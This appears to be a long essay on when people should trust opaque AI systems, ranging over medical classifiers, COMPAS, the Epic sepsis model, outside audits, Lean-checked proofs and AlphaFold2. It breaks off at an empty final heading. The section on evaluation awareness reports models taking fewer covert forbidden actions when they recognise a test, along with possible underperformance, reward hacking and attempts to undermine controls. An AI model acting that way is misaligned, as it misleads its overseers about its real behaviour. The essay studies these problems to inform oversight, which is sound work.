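Suppose the radiologist accepts that she doesn't know whether her patient has pneumonia. If the classifier's output is 95% likely to be right given all her evidence, she has no reason to be less than 95% confident in it. Similarly, a juror who refuses to hold the Blue Bus company liable should still think it 80% likely that one of its buses caused the crash.

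She might still distrust the output in another way, by declining to rely on it without a check. If people may act only on what they know, she has to order another scan. But doctors often treat a probable infection before anyone knows what it is. They can act on the judgment that pneumonia is very likely without believing outright that the patient has it. A 5% chance of error is an equally strong reason for another scan whether or not a correct output would give her knowledge.

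Courts may have their own reasons for refusing to rely on statistics. A verdict assigns blame, and it may be unfair to blame a company because of the number of buses it runs. This concern doesn't apply to a doctor who prescribes antibiotics, because the doctor isn't blaming the patient.

Vandenburgh's argument does support the more modest conclusion that the radiologist should watch for signs of another illness and be ready to change the treatment. That is good advice, but it applies equally to a transparent test that is wrong 5% of the time. The loss of knowledge is a special reason to distrust the classifier only when the cause of that loss, such as a shortcut, also makes the output less likely to be true.

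Doctors can also face practical pressure to accept a single output. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, although an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary treatment, while overriding it means documenting the decision and risking harm to the patient if the tool was right. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* suggests that a doctor could in principle be liable for not using an accurate system that would have prevented a misdiagnosis.

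*Explainability matters* (2025) analyses the incentives of a doctor who cannot tell whether a particular output of an opaque system is right. Under some liability rules, agreeing with the system is her safest course even if it is right less than half the time. A doctor who agrees for this reason does not trust the system.

### Designing defeaters

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, propose that systems include information about whether a given output is right. They call a user *epistemically dependent* on a system if its outputs are difficult for her to verify independently. Transparency does not always remove this dependence. If a program answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, its user can understand it completely and still be unable to tell whether a given answer is right.

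They suggest that designers list the ways a system could go wrong and provide a defeater for each, as engineers already do for mechanical failures. Their list covers ordinary inaccuracy, changes in the data, missing information, social bias and spurious correlations. If a program labels the animal in a video clip "cat" from the pictures alone, a second program that detects barking would supply a rebutting defeater. A warning that an input is unlike anything in the training data would be an undercutting defeater. They know of no readily available tool for spurious correlations, and advise only that designers consult the scientific literature before building a system.

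A defeater helps only if someone notices it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recount how the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the identification system, so it picked up a plane on the ground at an Iranian base and labelled the approaching aircraft as military. The crew had a schedule that listed the flight but overlooked the entry, partly because of confusion over time zones. Another screen showed that the aircraft was climbing, not descending as an attacker would, but that screen was too far from the people tracking the flight.

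### The Dutch tax agency

Their main case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013 the Dutch tax agency added an algorithm to its checks on benefit applications. The algorithm flagged some applications as potentially fraudulent, and an official then decided whether to investigate. Managers deliberately gave officials as little information as possible, so at this stage an official saw only whether the algorithm had flagged the application. The algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the agency's use of dual nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

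Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think officials should have seen which features counted most towards the label and how uncertain that label was. The system could also have looked for signs of honesty. The fraudsters who had prompted the checks used fake addresses, so a record of living at the stated address and paying taxes for several years would have counted in an applicant's favour. Applicants could have submitted their own evidence. The system could also have tested whether changing only a protected characteristic, such as nationality, would have changed the label.

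Buijsman and Veluwenkamp classify this last warning as a rebutting defeater, but it looks more like an undercutting one. It is a good reason to disregard the label, since the label depended on nationality, but it is not evidence that the applicant is honest. If the algorithm has already taken the address record into account, an official who counts it again will give it too much weight. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recognise this, and also that officials might decide worse if they struggle to combine so many pieces of information. But Buijsman and Veluwenkamp already knew which mistakes the algorithm had made when they wrote their proposals for the tax agency.

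They mention that it may also help to tell users when a system has looked for defeaters and found none. How much this helps depends on how many errors the system catches. Suppose it flags 80% of the X-ray classifier's errors and 5% of its correct outputs. An output without a warning is then right about 98.9% of the time, and an output with a warning is right about 54% of the time. If the system caught only 10% of the errors, an output without a warning would be hardly more likely to be right than if there were no warning system. When a classifier is opaque, nobody can be sure that the designers' list of faults to check for includes the most important ones.

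### Models that report doubt

A model can also warn the user by reporting low confidence or declining to answer. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) calls this epistemic humility and distinguishes it from accuracy, since a system can overstate its certainty in a correct answer or properly mark a wrong one as unverified. Humility does not mean hedging everything. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma make this point about doctors in *Computer Says*, arguing that they should admit the limits of their knowledge without playing down their expertise.

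Reported confidence is most useful when it is *calibrated*, meaning that outputs with a reported confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time, and so on for other levels. The radiologist learns more about her patient from a calibrated figure than from the model's overall accuracy, but the figure is still a statistic about all the images that receive it. Reported confidence can also fail along with the model, as in the COVID-19 networks, where it depended on the same shortcuts as the answers.

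Declining to answer can be tested more directly. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) took multiple-choice medical questions and removed either the correct answer or the information needed to find it. Each altered question included an option to indicate what was missing, and the models were told to choose it if it was the most appropriate. Any other choice counted as a confident wrong answer. Declining is easier in this test than in a clinic, where nobody offers "not enough information" as a possible answer. The paper also used open-ended questions, for which graders judged whether each response acknowledged the missing information. The choice of graders affected how safe the models appeared.

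These tests cover only cases where something is missing. When a classifier relies on the letter in the corner of an X-ray, the image contains everything the classifier uses, so it may give a wrong diagnosis with no sign of uncertainty.

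## Secret models and models that recognise tests

A neural network is opaque whether it is good or bad, so its opacity is usually weak evidence about its quality. Secrecy can be stronger evidence, because when a company chooses not to reveal something about its model, the choice may reflect what the company knows. Even a company that publishes all its test results may mislead people if its model behaves differently during tests.

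### What silence suggests

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when sellers can prove their quality for free, buyers should take silence as a sign of the lowest quality. Suppose many companies sell diagnostic models whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own model's quality, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every company stays silent, buyers expect 50. A company whose model has a quality of 80 gains by proving it, and so does every other company above 50. Once these companies have disclosed, the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. The average among the silent falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only the companies with the worst models have nothing to gain by disclosing.

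For this argument, a figure counts as disclosure only if someone can check it, because a company with a bad model can also print "95% accurate" in a brochure.

It also requires disclosure to be free, which it often isn't. Suppose disclosure costs each company 10 points' worth of income, perhaps because it shows rivals how to copy the model. A company of quality q earns q − 10 if it discloses. If it and every company below it stay silent, it earns q/2, the average quality buyers expect. Disclosing earns more only if q − 10 is more than q/2, so q must be above 20. Buyers therefore expect silent companies to average 10 rather than 0. If disclosure costs 30, companies up to 60 stay silent and buyers expect an average of 30. At a cost of 50, nobody discloses and silence gives buyers no information.

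Some companies stay silent because they have never measured their model's quality. If this is true of half of all companies, buyers should expect a quality of about 41 from a silent one, since they cannot distinguish these companies from the ones hiding a bad result. Inattentive buyers weaken the argument too. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people are not suspicious enough of sellers who withhold information. If half of all buyers ignore silence and still expect 50, companies with a quality of up to about 33 do better by saying nothing. An attentive buyer should then expect about 17 from a silent company.

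Security is another good reason to keep a model secret, because publishing its weights may help attackers find images that fool it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the most advanced AI systems, accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

How much a doctor should infer from a company's silence therefore depends on what the company is withholding. The company that sells the X-ray classifier could publish the classifier's accuracy at a second hospital cheaply and without helping a competitor. If it has had the classifier for years and hasn't published that figure, the doctor has some reason to suspect that the figure is bad or that nobody has measured it. She should infer much less from the company's refusal to publish the weights. She should infer nothing from its failure to state the rule the network learned, because the company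 doesn't know the rule either.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US maker of electronic health records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The program was a fairly simple logistic regression, so its opacity came mainly from secrecy. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's program independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the program's advantage over guessing was at most half what Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the program missed 67% of the sepsis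 cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the program before they use it. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC. Different definitions of sepsis probably explain part of the gap. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria to decide who had sepsis and when it began, while Epic had relied on billing codes and the time when doctors started treatment. A program can do well by Epic's standard by reacting to what doctors do once they suspect sepsis, but a warning at that point is of little use.

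This case shows why an unverifiable figure is not what Grossman and Milgrom meant by disclosure, though one program can't establish how often secrecy hides poor performance. The Michigan researchers found the problem without the formula, by comparing the program's scores with their own patients' records. Any hospital using the program had its own scores and records.

### COMPAS and Glenn Rodríguez

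COMPAS is a program that many US courts and prisons use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. Its developer treats the weight of each input as a trade secret. A Wisconsin judge considered Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program calculated it. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence, but ruled that a score must not determine a sentence and that judges must receive a written warning about the program's limits, including its secrecy.

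*Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) discusses the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. He had a model record of rehabilitation, but the parole board denied him parole, citing his COMPAS score. Part of the score came from a questionnaire that an evaluator had filled in. Rodríguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and identified one answer that seemed to have raised his score unfairly. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison authorities urging them to reassess it, but nothing changed.

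Symons and Alvarado acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell whether this answer caused his high score, because COMPAS uses many other inputs. But the board did not need certainty to give the score less weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people with his score reoffend, but that if this answer caused the high score, he should have received a score at which only 30% do. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the board should estimate his risk at 45%. The developer could have found out whether the answer made the difference by running the program again with the other answer, without publishing the formula.

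Outsiders could measure how well COMPAS works overall despite the secrecy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that it predicted reoffending correctly about 65% of the time, and that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did equally well. A company whose product can be matched using two facts has an obvious motive for secrecy, but so does a company with a much better formula. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label. Symons and Alvarado consider ProPublica's method faulty, while others see a disagreement about which measure of fairness matters, but Symons and Alvarado's own complaint does not depend on who is right.

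### People who cannot contest a score

The complaint is that the use of COMPAS wronged Rodríguez as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls such wrongs *epistemic injustice*. In *hermeneutical* injustice, unfair social arrangements keep people from understanding what has happened to them, as when Rodríguez could not learn how the program had produced his score. In *testimonial* injustice, people receive less credibility than they deserve. Symons and Alvarado think the supervisor suffered this kind of harm, because the authorities gave the program more credibility than someone who knew the prisoner.

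In another of their examples, a university dean uses commercial software to decide whether to keep an art historian. The software counts citations and recent articles, which suit engineering better than art history, where exhibition catalogues and older work matter. The department head objects, but the company's methods are secret and the dean follows the software's recommendation. If a consultant with a checklist had reached the same verdict, the head could have asked about the checklist and explained what was wrong with it.

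Alvarado believes people can suffer this harm even when an algorithm does the task better than they do, according to the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*. If so, the harm alone is not a reason to think a score is wrong, and Rodríguez could justly complain about an accurate one.

But closing a system to challenge can also make it less accurate. People being considered for parole, for example, know things about themselves that evaluators and databases get wrong, and they have a strong motive to find mistakes. If 4% of scores rest on a wrong answer and people could get three-quarters of those answers corrected, allowing challenges would reduce the share to 1%. Some people would also challenge correct answers, so the gain depends on someone checking their claims.

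### Distrusting the institution

Hospitals usually choose diagnostic models for their patients, and a hospital's assurance may be the only evidence a patient has about a model. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, therefore shift attention from patients' lack of trust to institutions that may not deserve it.

Hawley described distrust as not relying on someone to meet a commitment, and applied this account only to individuals. De Proost and Pozzi extend it to institutions and, drawing on criticisms by Demir-Doğuoğlu and McLeod, change it in two ways. People can distrust an institution and still rely on it, because a sick person may have no other hospital to go to (the *distrust-despite-reliance condition*). They can also distrust an institution because it lacks a commitment it ought to have, such as to care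 properly for patients like them (the *absence-of-commitment condition*).

Large institutions tend to be hard to understand from outside, which Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd call *institutional opacity*. An opaque model can make this worse by adding suppliers, procedures and jargon. De Proost and Pozzi point out that patients with high NarxCare scores have no effective way to clear their records or learn what raised the scores. Those patients have reason to doubt that the hospital is committed to treating them, yet they still need the hospital for pain relief.

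Past failures can make such doubts reasonable. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm used widely in US hospitals referred black patients for extra care less often than equally sick white patients. The algorithm used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need, and hospitals had spent less on black patients. A black patient who hears that her hospital has approved a new algorithm may fairly ask whether the hospital would have noticed a similar fault.

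Much of De Proost and Pozzi's account concerns the moral matters of betrayal and responsibility. Its epistemic part is that a hospital's approval is evidence for a model only to the extent that the hospital would have rejected a bad one. A patient who doubts the hospital's approval for this reason can believe the model's outputs before the hospital improves, and without changing her opinion of it, if an independent group tests the model on patients like her and publishes good results.

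### When a test differs from use

Good test results support trust only if a model behaves in use as it did in the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software could recognise a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during a test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have given the same result. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

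Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but something similar can arise in language models without anyone intending it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, defines *evaluation awareness* as a model's capability to distinguish testing from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly. It regards this as a side effect of the increasingly general reasoning that models acquire in training. The term applies if a model's outputs depend on cues that are more common in tests, such as an invented company whose email contains an implausibly convenient secret. It need not imply consciousness or a wish to deceive.

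Developers and outside researchers reported such behaviour repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Apollo Research and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found in 2025 that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they recognised an evaluation. The same year, the developer Anthropic reported that when it suppressed patterns inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour became somewhat more common. Both findings suggest that some good test results are partly due to models recognising the test, though neither shows that the models usually behave badly outside tests.

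By the rule of 3/n, a model that takes no forbidden action in 3,000 tests probably takes one in fewer than 0.1% of cases. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative about its behavior at other times, so the bound rises to 3/300, or 1%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound, however many tests the developer runs. In general, the bound is 3/(n(1 − r)), where r is the share of tests the model recognises, provided that the unrecognised tests resemble ordinary use.

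Nobody knows r precisely. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model could react to a test without mentioning it. An engineer could read the code of a program like Volkswagen's and find the instruction that checks for a test. Nobody can read a language model's weights this way, so its opacity makes a known problem harder to measure.

This reason for distrust has limits. A model may recognise a test and behave as it would otherwise, in which case the result is still valid. It may also behave worse in a test, for example if it treats an artificial scenario as a story in which nobody can get hurt. The problem is most serious for tests of how a model tends to behave. A correct answer to a hard mathematical question shows that the model can produce it, whether or not it recognised the test. A poor score is less conclusive, since the model might have performed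 below its ability. The X-ray classifier has no general ability to reason about its circumstances. It gives the same output for the same image in a test and in a clinic, so its tests cannot mislead in this way unless the images differ.

A language model's test results can mislead even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI advises evaluators to check for contamination, where a model does well because the questions or answers were in its training data, and for reward hacking, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. It also warns that a model's refusals can hide the behaviour a test is meant to measure.

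More realistic tests lower r, but the most direct remedy is to observe behaviour in actual use, which worked for the cars. That requires records that usually only the developer has.

### Letting outsiders in

Secrecy and test recognition have both led to the proposal that outside evaluators be given access to a developer's internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and that publishing more cannot fully solve the problem when some of the information must stay confidential. An auditor can examine that information and report a conclusion.

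Until recently such evaluators mostly worked from outside the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that they often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that they often tested only the finished version, shortly before release. Such testing comes too late to catch harm from a model the company is already using internally, and it leaves out the company's own monitoring and procedures. Evaluation awareness also makes the results harder to interpret.

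In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance and decides what falls into them.

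The earlier terms were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR began before the new arrangement, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. A veto lets a company publish only the favourable reviews. Even if those reviews are honest and accurate, readers who don't know how many the company commissioned can't tell whether they are seeing the only one or the best of five.

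METR's first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was allowed to say so and to list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

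There is some reason to trust that judgment, because METR does not approve every claim it reviews. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that a February 2026 report by Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that one catastrophic risk was very low.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026, with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Several of the projects address the difference between how models behave in tests and in use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether models try to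 undermine controls during internal use at OpenAI. Records of internal use come from work that nobody set up as a test, though they are an imperfect substitute for records of public use.

Critics object that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms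 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

These arrangements reduce secrecy but not the opacity that comes from scale. For a simpler product, a buyer might need little more than an end to the secrecy. The company that sells the X-ray classifier could let an independent hospital examine its training images and test records and publish the findings, whatever they were. This wouldn't give competitors the weights, so refusing would be harder to excuse than keeping the weights secret.

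## Outputs that can be checked without seeing inside the model

Outside assessors can reduce a company's secrecy, but they still can't see what a large network has learned. People can check some outputs without knowing this. If an opaque program gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them, however the program found them.

### Discovery and justification

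In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies an old distinction from the philosophy of science to opaque models. The *context of discovery* covers how scientists arrive at an idea, and the *context of justification* covers their reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accepted the structure because of experiments. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble when scientists treat a model's output as a finding, but not when the output only helps them decide which idea to pursue.

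One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Alex Davies and colleagues suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so some link probably existed. The researchers then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error and found that three inputs mattered most. The mathematicians used these three to construct a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature.

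Their first conjecture was false, as they showed by building unusual knots that violated it. They then revised it and proved the new version, which limits how far twice a knot's signature can be from its slope. The limit is a constant times the knot's volume, divided by the cube of another geometric quantity. Although the network got more than one knot in five wrong, the theorem holds for all hyperbolic knots, a very large class, and its proof does not rely on the network.

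The proof does not depend on the researchers' measurement of each input's influence, even if taking that measurement counts as looking inside the network. Duede argues that they could have found the same three inputs without it, by trying different combinations and seeing which predicted the signature best.

### When the source stops mattering

Suppose a mathematician receives proofs from two sources. She expects half of the first source's proofs to be correct, but only 1% of the second's. She runs one proof from each through a checker that accepts every correct proof and one incorrect proof in a million. If both pass, she should be 99.9999% sure of the first and 99.99% sure of the second, so the source makes almost no difference. If the checker instead accepted one incorrect proof in ten, the figures would be 91% and 9%.

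Once an output has passed a strict, independent check, knowing how the model produced it gives little or no further evidence of whether it is true. A check is independent if the model's errors are no more likely to pass it than errors from any other source. A second classifier trained on the same X-rays would be a poor check on the first, because both might rely on the same letter in the corner of the image.

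### A machine-found proof

In 2026, opaque models found proofs for several famous open problems, and computer programs then checked the proofs. One was the invariant subspace problem. It concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator sends some line into itself. The problem asks whether something similar is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. Must every bounded operator, meaning one that cannot stretch points by an unlimited factor, send some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of the zero point and the whole space? (A closed subspace contains all its limit points.)

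People had made mistakes about the invariant subspace problem before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes. They withdrew their argument after a gap in it came to light a few days later.

The answer is no. On November 14, 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic found a way to construct an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and on December 2 the company published it as a five-page paper, along with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, which are the same whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof.

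The website Go Check Yourself repeated the check independently. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms. The auditors also tested whether Lean would reject a false claim. They deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false because every operator on this space has invariant subspaces that are not closed, and Lean rejected the proof.

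### What still needs human judgment

Lean can establish that a formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found operators without closed invariant subspaces on some Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. If Anthropic's formal statement had been about Banach spaces in general, a valid proof could have left the open problem unsolved. The auditors therefore traced every definition in the statement back to its basic terms and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert space.

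According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. A separate document lists the known differences. For example, the Lean version obtains the operator as a limit in a weaker sense, and one estimate contains an extra factor of two. These differences affect how the result is reached but don't change it.

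Checking that a formal statement says what was intended is usually far less work than checking its proof. In August 2026, Anthropic's models wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that, according to Anthropic, contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Nobody could check a proof that long by hand, so the proof is opaque, like the model. But the theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program confirmed the statement matched the one already in Lean's standard library. For a new problem, the library may not contain the statement, in which case people have to read the definitions themselves.

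Checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem that was only a few lines long. Lean had two ways of cutting a piece out of a text, and in one odd case they gave different results. The bogus proof used both to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. The fault was outside the kernel, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms in Lean would have seen an extra one. This is why careful auditors inspect the axioms and use several checkers.

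The security firm discovered the bug while using a language model to review code. A model that keeps submitting proofs until one passes may likewise come across a flaw in the checker that no honest mistake would exploit. Its false proofs would then be more likely to pass than a person's, so whether to trust a proof that passed would again depend on how it was produced.

### Koskinen on trust between scientists

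Most sciences check outputs by observation or experiment rather than by proof. Duede's other case is a network that predicted aftershock locations much better than the existing theory, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.583. Researchers found that three measures of stress in the ground accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that a theory based on these measures can be justified without knowing what the network learned. This is right if geophysicists test the theory against real earthquakes, because a theory that had only been shown to match the network might share its mistakes.

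But scientists also treat the outputs of opaque models as findings. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that this breaks the networks of trust on which science depends. A biologist often relies on a statistician whose work she isn't qualified to check. Many philosophers, including Hardwig, think this is acceptable only because she can trust the statistician, who is responsible for doing the work honestly and carefully. Koskinen calls this the *necessary trust view*. Training, peer review and good records give scientists reasons for such trust.

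On this view, scientists may use instruments they don't understand as long as somebody else does. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works trusts the engineers who designed it. But if a network is essentially opaque, nobody knows everything relevant about how it works. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full responsibility for it, so a biologist who uses it has no one to trust.

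Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek, who base reliance on tests and track records, describe well how scientists use opaque models. She objects that they explain reliance on a machine, not trust in a responsible person. Her objection implies that philosophers cannot yet fit a common scientific practice into their best account of how scientists depend on one another, not that the models' outputs are often false.

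In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that people can take responsibility for something without understanding it completely. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, even though they cannot follow what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists are likewise responsible for their results, though they do not fully understand their own thinking. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would give developers an excuse when their products fail.

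The example of the child shows that people can be liable for something they don't understand. But a biologist also needs someone with good grounds for saying that the output is probably right, and parents seldom have such grounds for a three-year-old's claims. Peters's better point is that developers can design, monitor and test a model until they have them.

### AlphaFold2

*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann 2025) offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's argument. This neural network from DeepMind predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but nobody can say in full what it learned. Ortmann argues that scientists can still rely on it because experiments have established its reliability and trustworthy researchers evaluated it. Scientists therefore don't need anyone who can answer for everything inside the network, as long as there are people who can answer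 for the tests.

The most important tests came from CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. According to a blog post from the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, CASP is a blind test on proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences, and the assessors do not know which team made which prediction. In 2020, AlphaFold2's median score was about 92 out of 100, and many of its predictions were practically indistinguishable from the laboratories' results.

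This design prevents several problems that make other test scores hard to interpret. The network could not have memorised unpublished structures, and DeepMind could not choose easy proteins or hide a bad result. Duede treats protein folding as a case of justification, which implies that opacity should stop scientists from evaluating the reasons for a finding. The CASP results suggest that a good enough test can give scientists reasons to accept a finding without seeing inside the model.

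AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 indicates that the protein's backbone is probably very accurate at that point, while a score below 50 means that the predicted shape should not be relied on. A biologist can therefore use one part of a prediction and ignore another. The scores come from the same network as the predictions, so they are not an independent check, but researchers can compare them with measured structures to see how reliable they are. The scores are informative, but high-scoring parts of a prediction can still be wrong. In one protein, AlphaFold2 gave two amino acids scores of 93.9 and 90.5 but misplaced their side chains, the parts that branch off the backbone.

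Ortmann's reply works for proteins like those in the tests. But CASP can only show that AlphaFold2 is reliable for the kinds of protein that laboratories have managed to measure. For a very different protein, Koskinen's complaint still has some force, because nobody understands what the network learned well enough to tell whether its prediction will be accurate.

Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists accept most of AlphaFold's predictions without testing them and use them in further work, such as the search for new drugs, where experiments come much later. AlphaFold has predicted over 200 million structures, but only about 300,000 have been measured, so at most about one prediction in 670 can be compared with a measurement. Zakharova still counts the predictions as scientific knowledge, and accepts that such knowledge can therefore be strongly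 opaque. Whether or not an untested prediction counts as knowledge, it is only as likely to be right as AlphaFold's record on similar proteins indicates.

### Images of black holes

Black holes are a harder case, because nobody can visit one to compare it with its picture. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but there are too few of them to determine a unique image. Algorithms have to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth. This work is slow. The team published images in 2019, 2024 and 2025 from data collected in 2017, 2018 and 2021. Neural networks could speed it up, and Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting such methods:

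1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
3. Researchers first test the method on something they have already studied by other means.
4. The method's results agree with those of independent methods.

The third condition applies to familiar cases and the fourth to new ones. None of the conditions requires seeing inside the network. An example from cosmology shows why the first condition matters. A network trained on one set of simulated universes could estimate the amount of matter in a universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program.

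The methods used alongside a model can also add reasons for distrust. The PRIMO algorithm produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is not a neural network, and experts do not generally regard it as opaque. But it learned what black holes look like from about 30,000 simulated images, and the extra sharpness comes from those simulations. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, no simulation matches all the observations, and scientists cannot tell which assumption is wrong. If they used PRIMO there, its images could contain errors from the simulations that nobody could trace. A fairly transparent method that depends on opaque simulations may therefore deserve more suspicion than an opaque network whose results other methods confirm.

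Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if they share assumptions. Suppose two methods each have a 10% chance of adding the same false feature to an image. If their errors are independent, both will add it only 1% of the time. If both learned the feature from the same simulations, that rate could be close to 10%.

Doboszewski and Elder would allow opaque networks to monitor black holes that astronomers have already photographed, at the same resolution, because older methods can check the results. They are more cautious about using the networks beyond these conditions. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) similarly concludes that scientists need established knowledge of a subject to filter the outputs of generative models. Where that knowledge is missing, it may be impossible to use the models reliably.

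### Where checking runs out

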